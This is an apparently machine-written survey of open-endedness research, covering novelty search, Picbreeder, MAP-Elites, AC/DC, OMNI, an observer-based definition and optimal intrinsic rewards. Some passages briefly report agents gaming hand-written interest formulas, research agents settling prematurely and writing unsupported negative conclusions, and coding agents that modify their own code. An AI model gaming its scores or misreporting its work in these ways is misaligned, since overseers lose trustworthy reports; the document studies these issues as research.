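| Maze | Selection | Runs solved | Mean trials to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | – |
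| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 of 40 | – |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting the robots that came closest to the goal was no better than selecting at random. NEAT protects unusual networks from competition, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of variety in the population. But Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to be deceptive. The result shows that deception can make a goal-directed search fail completely, but it shows little about how often this happens in problems that were not designed to be deceptive.

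The 2011 paper added a harder problem. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and it could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Goal-directed selection rewarded distance. Novelty search described behaviour by the robot's position at one-second intervals, so falling over in a new way could score as highly as walking well.

The task had no finishing line, so the results are the distances walked. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from goal-directed search walked 2.88. The longest distances were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 for goal-directed search. Novelty search was ahead even at the beginning, when a greedy method might be expected to have the advantage. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04. More than 40 per cent of the goal-directed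 runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a repeating rhythm.

Novelty search needs an environment where behaving differently is hard. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, robots could finish somewhere new just by wandering across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search solved it in 2.

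Novelty search also doesn't select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find an approximate solution and a conventional score to refine it. They claim that closeness to a goal is only one of many kinds of information that can guide a search, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" in general.

### A car descended from a face

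Stanley also draws on evidence from an online experiment, described by Secretan, Beato and colleagues in *Picbreeder*, in which visitors to a website bred pictures. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), a visitor saw 15 similar images and typically clicked on the most interesting one. A small neural network generated each image, and the site mutated the chosen image's network in 15 slightly different ways to produce the next set. Visitors could share their pictures, and anyone could continue breeding from a shared one, so a picture's family tree could include the work of several strangers.

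Stanley found a picture that looked like an alien's face and began breeding from it. By chance, the round eyes moved lower and started to look like wheels. He selected for that resemblance and ended up with a picture of a sports car.

In slides for a 2014 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, Stanley argues that he could only have found the car by not looking for it. Someone who wanted a car would not have picked the face, because it did not look like a car. He would not have bred the face himself, so he depended on a stranger with other interests. Stanley gives the same kind of history for pictures of a teapot, a skull, a butterfly, a penguin, a lamp and the planet Jupiter, and concludes that stepping stones almost never resemble the final product. He adds that trying to evolve such pictures again, with the finished picture as the target, does not work.

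The family trees are good evidence that stepping stones need not resemble what they lead to, but weaker evidence for novelty search. Visitors chose the pictures that interested them, not necessarily those furthest from earlier pictures. Once the eyes looked like wheels, Stanley also had a goal, which he reached by selecting the most car-like pictures. His story fits a mixture of wandering and pursuing nearby goals at least as well as it fits abandoning goals. Researchers have since put AI models in the visitors' place to study how they choose pictures.

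The attempts to breed a picture twice may also have failed because they had to find one exact picture among a vast number, which would be difficult even if the measure of closeness were not deceptive. Whoever first bred the skull would presumably have been happy with any skull, or with something else altogether.

### Who decides which differences count

The first objection to novelty search is that the behaviour description reintroduces the target. Any two behaviours differ in many ways, and the designer decides which differences the algorithm measures. In the mazes, the behaviour description and the goal were both positions. The algorithm had no information about where the goal was, but the description already fixed the fact that it would be a position. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this choice of description reflects what mattered in the task, which was reaching a certain location.

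The four-room building shows how much this choice can matter. If the description is the agent's final position, solving the lever puzzle in room C scores the same as standing next to the levers and doing nothing. If it is the last image the agent saw, every visit to the random screen in room B counts as a new behaviour, and the noisy-TV problem returns. To make the puzzle count, the designer would have to include the levers or the lamp in the description, which requires suspecting in advance that they are important.

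The 2011 paper contains a partial test of the objection, because Lehman and Stanley tried several other descriptions in the hard maze:

- They recorded the robot's position at 200 points along its route, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.
- They laid a grid over the maze and counted all finishing points in the same square as identical. On a grid of only 16 squares, a solution took 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as before. On all but the two coarsest grids, performance hardly changed.
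- They described each robot by a single number that depended only on its final distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

The last description fails because it treats all places at the same distance from the goal as one behaviour. After enough robots have finished in a dead end 50 units from the goal, a robot that finishes 50 units away on the correct route earns almost no reward. The precision of the description therefore mattered much less than whether it kept the stepping stones distinct. But the descriptions that worked well all recorded where the robot was. A designer does not need to know the route to the goal, but does need to know which kinds of difference in behaviour matter for reaching it. That is easy for mazes and walking, but may be most of the problem for a goal such as a scientific discovery.

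One reply is to take the choice of relevant features away from the designer. Lehman and Stanley mention a universal measure of behavioural distance, based on algorithmic information theory, that Faustino Gomez proposed in 2009. In measures of this type, two recordings are close together if a short program can turn one into the other. But two recordings of random twitching have almost nothing in common, so a robot that twitched at random would keep appearing new. Another option is to train a neural network to compress recordings of behaviour into a few numbers, and to use those numbers as the description. Such a network tends to preserve whatever varies most in the recordings, which may not be what anyone cares about.

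### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods respond to a related complaint, that much of what is new is worthless. They search for many different behaviours and a good example of each. Lehman and Stanley (2011) presented an early one in *Evolving a diversity of virtual creatures through novelty search and local competition*. It rewards creatures for being novel and for outperforming the creatures most similar to them.

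The best-known method is MAP-Elites, short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. With two features of a walking robot, say step height and step length, and ten divisions of each, there are 100 cells.
2. The designer also picks a measure of performance, such as speed.
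3. The algorithm tries some random candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in any cell.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the occupant with a small change, and tries out the copy.
5. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own features, if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the occupant. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
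6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the experimenter stops the run.

A slow robot with high steps never has to compete with a fast robot that shuffles. In the maze with the misleading corridor, the cells could be areas of floor and the performance measure could be closeness to the goal. The robot at the bend, 14 metres away, would stay in the archive and keep producing offspring, some of which would get further along the open route.

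*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a practical use of MAP-Elites, in which Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues evolved a broad repertoire of walking gaits for a robot. If damaged, the robot could adapt quickly by drawing on this repertoire. A search for the single fastest gait would have given it no alternatives to try.

Part of the objection holds for quality-diversity methods, because the designer now specifies both the features and a score. They keep Lehman and Stanley's central point that a behaviour should not be eliminated for scoring lower than a behaviour of a different kind.

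### Evolving the problems as well

These methods still run out of new things to find. Stanley and colleagues expect them to stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze or a walking simulator contains only so many possibilities. A robot can keep finishing a millimetre from where any earlier one did, but nobody would call this a discovery. In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees were one solution to survival, and they made another solution, the giraffe, possible. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the most powerful open-ended system would generate both new challenges and new solutions to them.

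*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, keeps one archive of models and another of tasks.

The models begin as at least three specialised versions of the same base model, for example one for code and one for mathematics. To make a new model, the system blends two parents' differences from the base, adds the blend to the base, and perturbs the result with a little noise. A larger language model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. Depending on how many models can solve an existing task, it writes a harder version, an easier one or a new variant. Another model judges whether each new task differs enough from the three most similar earlier tasks. The system also removes models that produce gibberish and tasks that no model can solve.

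The system describes each model's behaviour with a skill vector, which has a 1 for every task the model solves and a 0 for every task it fails. It scores a model by its mean distance from the k nearest models that perform better, and always keeps the best performer. This score is close to the novelty score, except that worse-performing models don't count as neighbours.

Suppose there are four tasks. Model P solves the first three, Q solves the first two, and R solves only the fourth. Let the distance between two models be the number of tasks on which their results differ, and let k be 1, so that a model's score is its distance from the nearest better model. P is the best and stays. Q differs from P on one task, so it scores 1. R is nearest to Q and differs from it on three tasks, so it scores 3. If there is room for two models, the system keeps P and R, which together solve all four tasks,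 although Q solves twice as many tasks as R.

After the evolution, Dai and colleagues selected teams of three or eight models that together solved the largest number of synthetic tasks, then tested them on standard benchmarks that the system had not used. They measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one team member answered correctly. They also tested the harder case in which the team must give one answer. The table shows the differences in percentage points for teams of eight. The control is eight attempts by one ordinary model of the same size, and the large model gets one attempt.

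| Base model | Coverage, vs control | Coverage, vs large model | Single answer, vs control | Single answer, vs large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.04 | +8.83 | +0.34 | −2.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.61 | +9.78 | −0.83 | −1.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.54 | +9.48 | +0.50 | +1.37 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.04 | +12.69 | +7.92 | +4.94 |

The teams' big leads in coverage over the large models arise partly because a team gets eight chances to be right and a large model gets one. Compared with the control, which also gets eight chances, the gain is substantial only for the DeepSeek models. Teams of eight beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by an average of 2.99 points of coverage, but they scored below it in all four families when they had to give a single answer.

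Dai and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on Lehman and Stanley's claim, running two earlier quality-diversity methods that optimised their models on data specific to the benchmarks. With eight models, AC/DC reached a coverage of 69.0 per cent, and the other two reached 66.5 and 65.4. With three models, its lead over the better of them was less than a point. AC/DC therefore did slightly better on the benchmarks without optimising for them. The missing target may not be the whole explanation, because AC/DC's models also benefited from tasks written by a much larger model. Evolving the tasks helped too, raising coverage with eight models by 3.62 points compared with evolving the models on a fixed set of synthetic tasks.

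Dai and colleagues note that the scientist model never changes, which limits the tasks that can appear, and that the evolving models mainly recombine skills their ancestors already had. Human reviewers rated 38 per cent of sampled synthetic tasks as creative, compared with 6 per cent of sampled benchmark tasks. In AC/DC, a language model trained on human writing judges what makes one task different from another, instead of a designer listing the features.

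## The view that people's interest decides what counts as progress

Jeff Clune and Jenny Zhang, at the University of British Columbia, want a judge of this kind to decide what an agent learns next. They argue that requiring things to be new and learnable excludes too little. A kitchen robot could lay out the silverware in slightly different patterns forever. Every pattern would be new and learnable, but almost none would be worth the trouble. People see this without a formula, and they also sense that some things are worth pursuing before they know what will come of them, as children do in play and scientists do when they enter an unexplored field.

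In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) argue that hand-written formulas for interest keep failing because agents find easy ways to score highly while producing little of value. They count novelty search among the examples, although two of the paper's four authors, Lehman and Stanley, invented it. They propose asking a language model what is interesting instead. People constantly write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned their sense of what is worth doing.

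*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis, Rocktäschel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) also starts from people, but it offers a definition instead of an algorithm. Under that definition, a system is open-ended only for a particular observer.

### A definition with an observer in it

The system turns out a series of products, which could be pictures, theorems or strategies for a game. The observer examines them in order and has a model that predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, meaning the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

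- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the expected value. Whenever the observer stops learning, there is always a later product that its frozen model would predict worse. Its predictions of any given product keep improving as long as it keeps learning.

Suppose a research student reads a laboratory's papers in order, and we measure the student's error in guessing what later papers contain:

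| Papers read | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | – | 3 | 6 |
| 25 | – | – | 4 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability. A growing body of science has this pattern. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student who knows only Newton's mechanics. The student would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work would help the student predict the later work.

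The random noise on the screen in room B fails the novelty condition because every frame comes from the same distribution, so a frozen model has the same expected error on all of them. If someone keeps switching the screen to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, the frames may keep getting less predictable, but they fail the learnability condition because the earlier kinds of noise don't help the observer predict the next one.

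AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a less obvious case. Its products are the successive versions of the program during training. The program's moves surprised expert players, who improved by studying them, so for them the program in training was both novel and learnable. Once training stops, the program no longer changes, so later versions are not novel.

The judgment also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy, and predicted only how each version would fare against it, would never have found any version novel. An average player would stop learning at some point, because the later versions play in a style too strange to imitate. The observer's memory matters too, since a person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is and then find the article on the chain rule harder than before.

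Since nobody can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues also define a version of open-endedness that holds up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended over that horizon.

### Where interest enters

Interest enters through the loss function ℓ, because the observer decides which errors to count. Neither condition includes it explicitly. The student in the example cares about a paper's method and results and ignores its typeface. If the loss function counted errors in predicting typefaces, a laboratory could qualify as open-ended by printing the same result in increasingly unusual fonts. Likewise, the robot's silverware patterns matter to an observer predicting the position of each fork, but not to one predicting which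 meals the robot can prepare.

Hughes and colleagues present this dependence on the observer as an advantage, since people disagree about what is interesting. Once the observer and the loss function are fixed, researchers can measure open-endedness, for instance by testing how well people predict what a system will do next. The observer must choose the loss function without knowing the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's products, invent better ones and grade those.

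They also restate the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. Given a fixed history, later products take more bits to describe, but a longer history reduces the number of bits needed for any given product. This is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, except that the learner whose descriptions get shorter can be a person watching the system instead of the system itself.

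Researchers can use the definition to test a system against a given interest, but not to choose the interest. A system can also satisfy it trivially. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on meet the novelty condition because they keep rising, although the observer would soon be unable to notice the difference. The definition also doesn't require the products to get better in any respect, which is the main complaint of researchers who judge progress by outside results.

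### OMNI

OMNI puts the choice of interest into practice. The name stands for open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness. In its basic form, the agent has a long list of possible tasks, and the algorithm decides which to practise:

1. It tests the agent regularly and records its success rate on each task.
2. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of each success rate. After an adjustment that gives more weight to tasks the agent rarely completes, the size of the gap between the two is the task's learning progress. The sign doesn't matter, so the agent also returns to tasks that it is forgetting.
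3. It gives tasks with more learning progress a higher chance of selection.
4. A language model reads which tasks the agent already does well, along with a few examples of good choices, and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
5. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

If two tasks show equal progress and the model classifies one as boring, the agent practises the other about a thousand times as often.

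In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to judge which tasks were interesting. One test used a version of Crafter, a gathering and crafting game, with the need to survive removed. They counted 15 of the game's original tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. They also included 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test, BabyAI, had 1,364 kinds of instruction in a small grid of rooms. The third, a simulated kitchen, had an unlimited number of tasks. GPT-4 invented them and wrote the code that checked for success. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

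| Choice of tasks | Crafter, interesting (of 15) | Crafter, all (of 105 possible) | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60 per cent in the kitchen. OMNI's advantage over learning progress alone was statistically significant in all three settings, but it was tiny in absolute terms in BabyAI, where the average success rate over all tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.75 per cent.

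The Crafter result is weaker evidence about interest than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. GPT-3 only had to reproduce their distinction between a new kind of task and the same task with a larger number. It did this well enough that the agent learned almost as much as one that used the researchers' own labels. More surprisingly, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. Presumably an agent that can find and cut wood needs little extra training to do it seven times.

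When the agent in the kitchen experiment relied on learning progress alone, its task list grew by random additions, most of which were too hard for it. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were both feasible and interesting, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

### Tasks written in code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that a language model writes the whole environment as a program. Their system works in a cycle:

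1. It picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that the agents failed.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task in English, which should be both learnable and interesting.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code for the physical world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
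4. A language model compares the new task with its closest relatives in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system drops it.
5. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. If the agent passes the test, the task enters the archive. If it fails, a language model revises the task. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

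In one run, simulated robots learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left boxes out of later platform tasks. Over the whole run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version called "Learning Progress Only". This version dropped the request for interesting tasks and the check in step 4, but a language model still proposed tasks suited to the agent's abilities. Despite its name, it did not choose environments by measured learning progress, which they left to future research. The full system scored significantly higher on two measures. The first was how widely its tasks spread over a map of their descriptions and code, in three runs where the researchers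 assumed the agents would solve every task. The second was the number of tasks that the system created, solved and rated as interesting compared with earlier ones, in five runs with real training.

For the second measure, a language model judged whether each task was interesting, so a system that had already used a language model to filter its tasks for interest was bound to do well. The first measure avoids this circularity, but tasks may be widely spread and still worthless. The automatic test of whether a robot had completed its task was also imperfect, agreeing with people's judgements 72.7 per cent of the time in a study with 50 participants.

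Researchers have since used language models widely to select promising candidates and to judge whether they differ, as Dai and colleagues did in AC/DC. Zhang and Clune's later work also relies on a harder kind of check. In their Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps agents on the basis of their scores on two programming benchmarks, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

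### Whether a model's taste can replace a person's

OMNI depends on the assumption that a language model will rate as interesting what people find interesting. Tenenbaum, Jamnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Matter of Interest* by comparing models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of people who had taken mathematics at college and of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with people's about which problems were interesting. But the models' ratings largely failed to reproduce the distribution of people's ratings, and corresponded only weakly to the reasons people gave.

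The missing variety in taste could matter a great deal for discovery. Stanley was able to turn an alien's face into a car on Picbreeder only because a stranger had liked the face enough to publish it. A judge with everyone's average taste might have discarded it.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. In each session, a model saw 100 pictures from the shared archive and either chose one to breed from or started from scratch. It then selected parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, and published one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran every condition six times with different random seeds. The usual model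 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the results with 9,758 pictures that people published on the original site between 2008 and about 2016.

They measured four things, using neural networks that turn pictures or sentences into lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together:

- Semantic recall takes the names of 1,824 common objects and measures how closely the best-matching picture in the archive resembles each one.
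- Visual coverage measures variety. A program picks 100 pictures that are as far apart as possible and finds the smallest radius at which circles around them take in the whole archive. A larger radius means a more varied archive.
- Semantic coverage is the same calculation on one-sentence captions of the pictures, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.
- Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree of published pictures branches.

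The table shows average scores. A persona is a short personality description that the model received at the start of a session.

| Who chose the pictures | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, no persona | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
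| Model, full memory of the session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

Without personas, the model was nearly as good as people at producing recognisable objects, but its archive was hardly more varied than one made by chance. It kept breeding from the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies. Agents that could see their last ten steps filled several archives with soda cans viewed from above. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. Even when a program made every choice within a session at random, the model's choice of which published picture to start from produced a lopsided family tree.

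People also took bigger steps than the model. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model reached a car from an abstract bird by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

Personas were meant to restore the variety of a crowd. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 of them, including a bored teenager who wants to break the system and someone looking for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren. With only 10 personas, each agent tended to stay in its own small part of the archive, and one looking for the red of terracotta clay published a large set of almost identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 pictures on offer, so it usually had to build on a picture made to suit a different persona's taste. Semantic coverage rose to 0.734, which is indistinguishable from the 0.730 for people given the standard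 error of 0.013.

Yet 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that looked like noise. These probably help to explain the high score, because a model can read almost anything into a dense pattern, whereas it gives a recognisable fox much the same caption every time. Captions that have little in common lie far apart, which raises semantic coverage. Messiness alone does not explain the score, since random choice also produced messy pictures and scored only 0.692. Earle and colleagues suspect that the agents had bred pictures to which the model responds strongly although people see nothing in them. An agent looking for a siren would keep a pattern in which it could claim to find one, and an agent looking for jealousy would then adapt the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so anything that misled it when choosing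 could also mislead it when captioning. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each picture several times to check whether the captions agree, but have not yet done so.

Visual coverage, which doesn't depend on captions, also rose with 1,000 personas, though not to the human level, so some of the added variety may be real. The instructions told the model to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", so the experiment didn't fully test free exploration. Picbreeder's visitors could pursue whatever they liked for as long as they liked. The researchers had to fix the sessions at 20 generations because the models published almost at once when they were free to stop.

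### Asking the people who know the question

The view that interest decides what counts as progress is easier to defend for pictures than for research, because nobody can be wrong about liking a picture, while a research idea can seem promising and lead nowhere. Kirgis and colleagues developed shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result.

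They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, worked on each paper's question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The authors scored the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

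The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, tried no new ones in the remaining time, and wrote a paper arguing that no such solution existed. One author called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

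The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. It's also unclear how good the program's judgement was, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

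The agents did badly at deciding which approaches deserved more effort after a disappointing result. OMNI's judge mostly has an easier problem, because it assesses a task from a description and a list of what the agent can do. The experiment provides little evidence about whether its agents can recognise a good question, because they did not choose their questions.

Two papers are a very small sample. A rerun of the second with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but it adds only one more attempt. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. They also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve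 itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

### What teaches a person and what teaches a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but doubt that it will keep working. OMNI in effect has the language model predict what a person would want to learn next. People and machines learn in different ways and start from different knowledge, so a task that would teach a person a great deal might teach a machine nothing, or the reverse. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn, so it judges a task for itself as it would for anyone else. In fields that no person has explored, it has no human judgements to draw on.

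OMNI partly answers this objection because it still measures the agent's own learning. A task on which the agent makes no progress gets little practice, however interesting people would find it. The objection still applies to the tasks OMNI throws out because they would bore people, even though they would teach the agent something. Faldor and colleagues themselves suggest that practicing many slight variations on one task could make an agent more robust. If so, dividing the weight of such variations by a thousand might discard useful practice. Doing so caused no visible harm in Crafter, but those experiments didn't test how well the agent coped with unfamiliar conditions.

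Hughes and colleagues offer a better reply, that the purpose of an open-ended system is to produce things that are valuable to people. Their definition allows any observer, including a machine, but gives priority to human observers. Once people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them, even if it is still learning, and they can no longer guide it or check that it is safe. In a field as broad as mathematics, a system might work only on obscure theorems that are new to it and that it can learn from, but that are of no use to anyone.

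This reply works if the aim is to make discoveries for people. It doesn't show that human interest is the best guide to what a machine should practise along the way, which is the claim Herrmann and Schmidhuber dispute. A stepping stone that looks dull to everyone may still lead to something people want. Hughes and colleagues' definition is also demanding, because a discovery beyond its audience's understanding doesn't count unless the machine teaches them enough to follow it.

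## The view that progress must be judged by an outside result

An activity can hold an agent's interest without doing the agent any good. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg therefore treat curiosity and the search for novelty as means to an end. In their view, exploring has brought progress if it helps an animal survive and reproduce, or if it helps a machine later do better at a task somebody cares about.

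Singh and colleagues start from a dispute in psychology. According to Clark Hull's drive theory, animals act to relieve needs such as hunger, and anything else becomes rewarding only because it has led to relief before. An animal would therefore have to learn to enjoy exploring, for example by finding food that way. Singh and colleagues recount two findings against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive. They conclude that animals evolved an innate motive to explore because exploring helped them reproduce.

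### The optimal reward

If evolution selects rewards by their results, researchers can run a similar selection on a computer. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe it as a search problem with four parts:

- A is an agent with a fixed way of learning.
- R is the set of reward functions the agent could have from birth.
- P is a probability distribution over the environments it might live in.
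- F is the fitness function, which scores a complete lifetime.

An agent with reward function r spends its life learning in an environment drawn from P, which produces a history h. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

where E averages over the environments and over chance events in the agent's life. In words, it is the reward function whose pursuit brings this particular agent the highest average fitness. The agent never sees F and tries only to collect r.

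The set R includes the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one. It could do better only if the agent gained more fitness by pursuing something other than fitness, and that possibility is less obvious.

### Water, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four connected rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners varied between lifetimes. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step, and its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

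Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. It penalised thirst by 0.04 per step, the penalty at which fitness peaked, although thirst doesn't itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

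The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness.

Out of 54,000 candidates, the best reward function for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This was in effect a small reward for opening boxes, whether or not they held food. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that opening boxes led to food only once food appeared. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed,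 while the agents rewarded for opening boxes ran back and forth between the two boxes. Running back and forth got them more food because the trip took less than the ten steps that a box took on average to close.

Singh and colleagues' third experiment, which they added in 2010, gives the clearest result. An agent searched for worms in three dead-end corridors. It could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and after it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned with a world model that took no account of where it had just looked, so it kept expecting food in places where it had found food before. Its reward was

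r = β_F × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action that it last took 2 steps ago earns a novelty bonus of 0.5 × β_c, and one from 100 steps ago earns 0.99 × β_c. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 environments.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
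|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it usually got stuck where it expected food. Under the best reward, which gave most of its weight to novelty, the agent explored the corridors systematically.

These experiments show that selection for something else can produce a reward for exploring, but not that it would do so from scratch, because Singh and colleagues chose in advance which features a reward function could use. In the worm experiment, the only features were eating and a novelty bonus, so the search only had to find the right weights.

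### Why the best reward depends on the learner

Each of these agents has a limitation that its reward makes up for. In the box experiment, the agent's life is too short to learn the best policy from food alone. In the worm experiment, the agent can't remember which corridors it has checked, and the novelty bonus partly substitutes for that memory. An agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a full view of its situation would eventually learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward.

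Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument about people by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best simply by wanting as many descendants as possible. Nobody has that understanding, so it helps to value intermediate things such as eating and sex.

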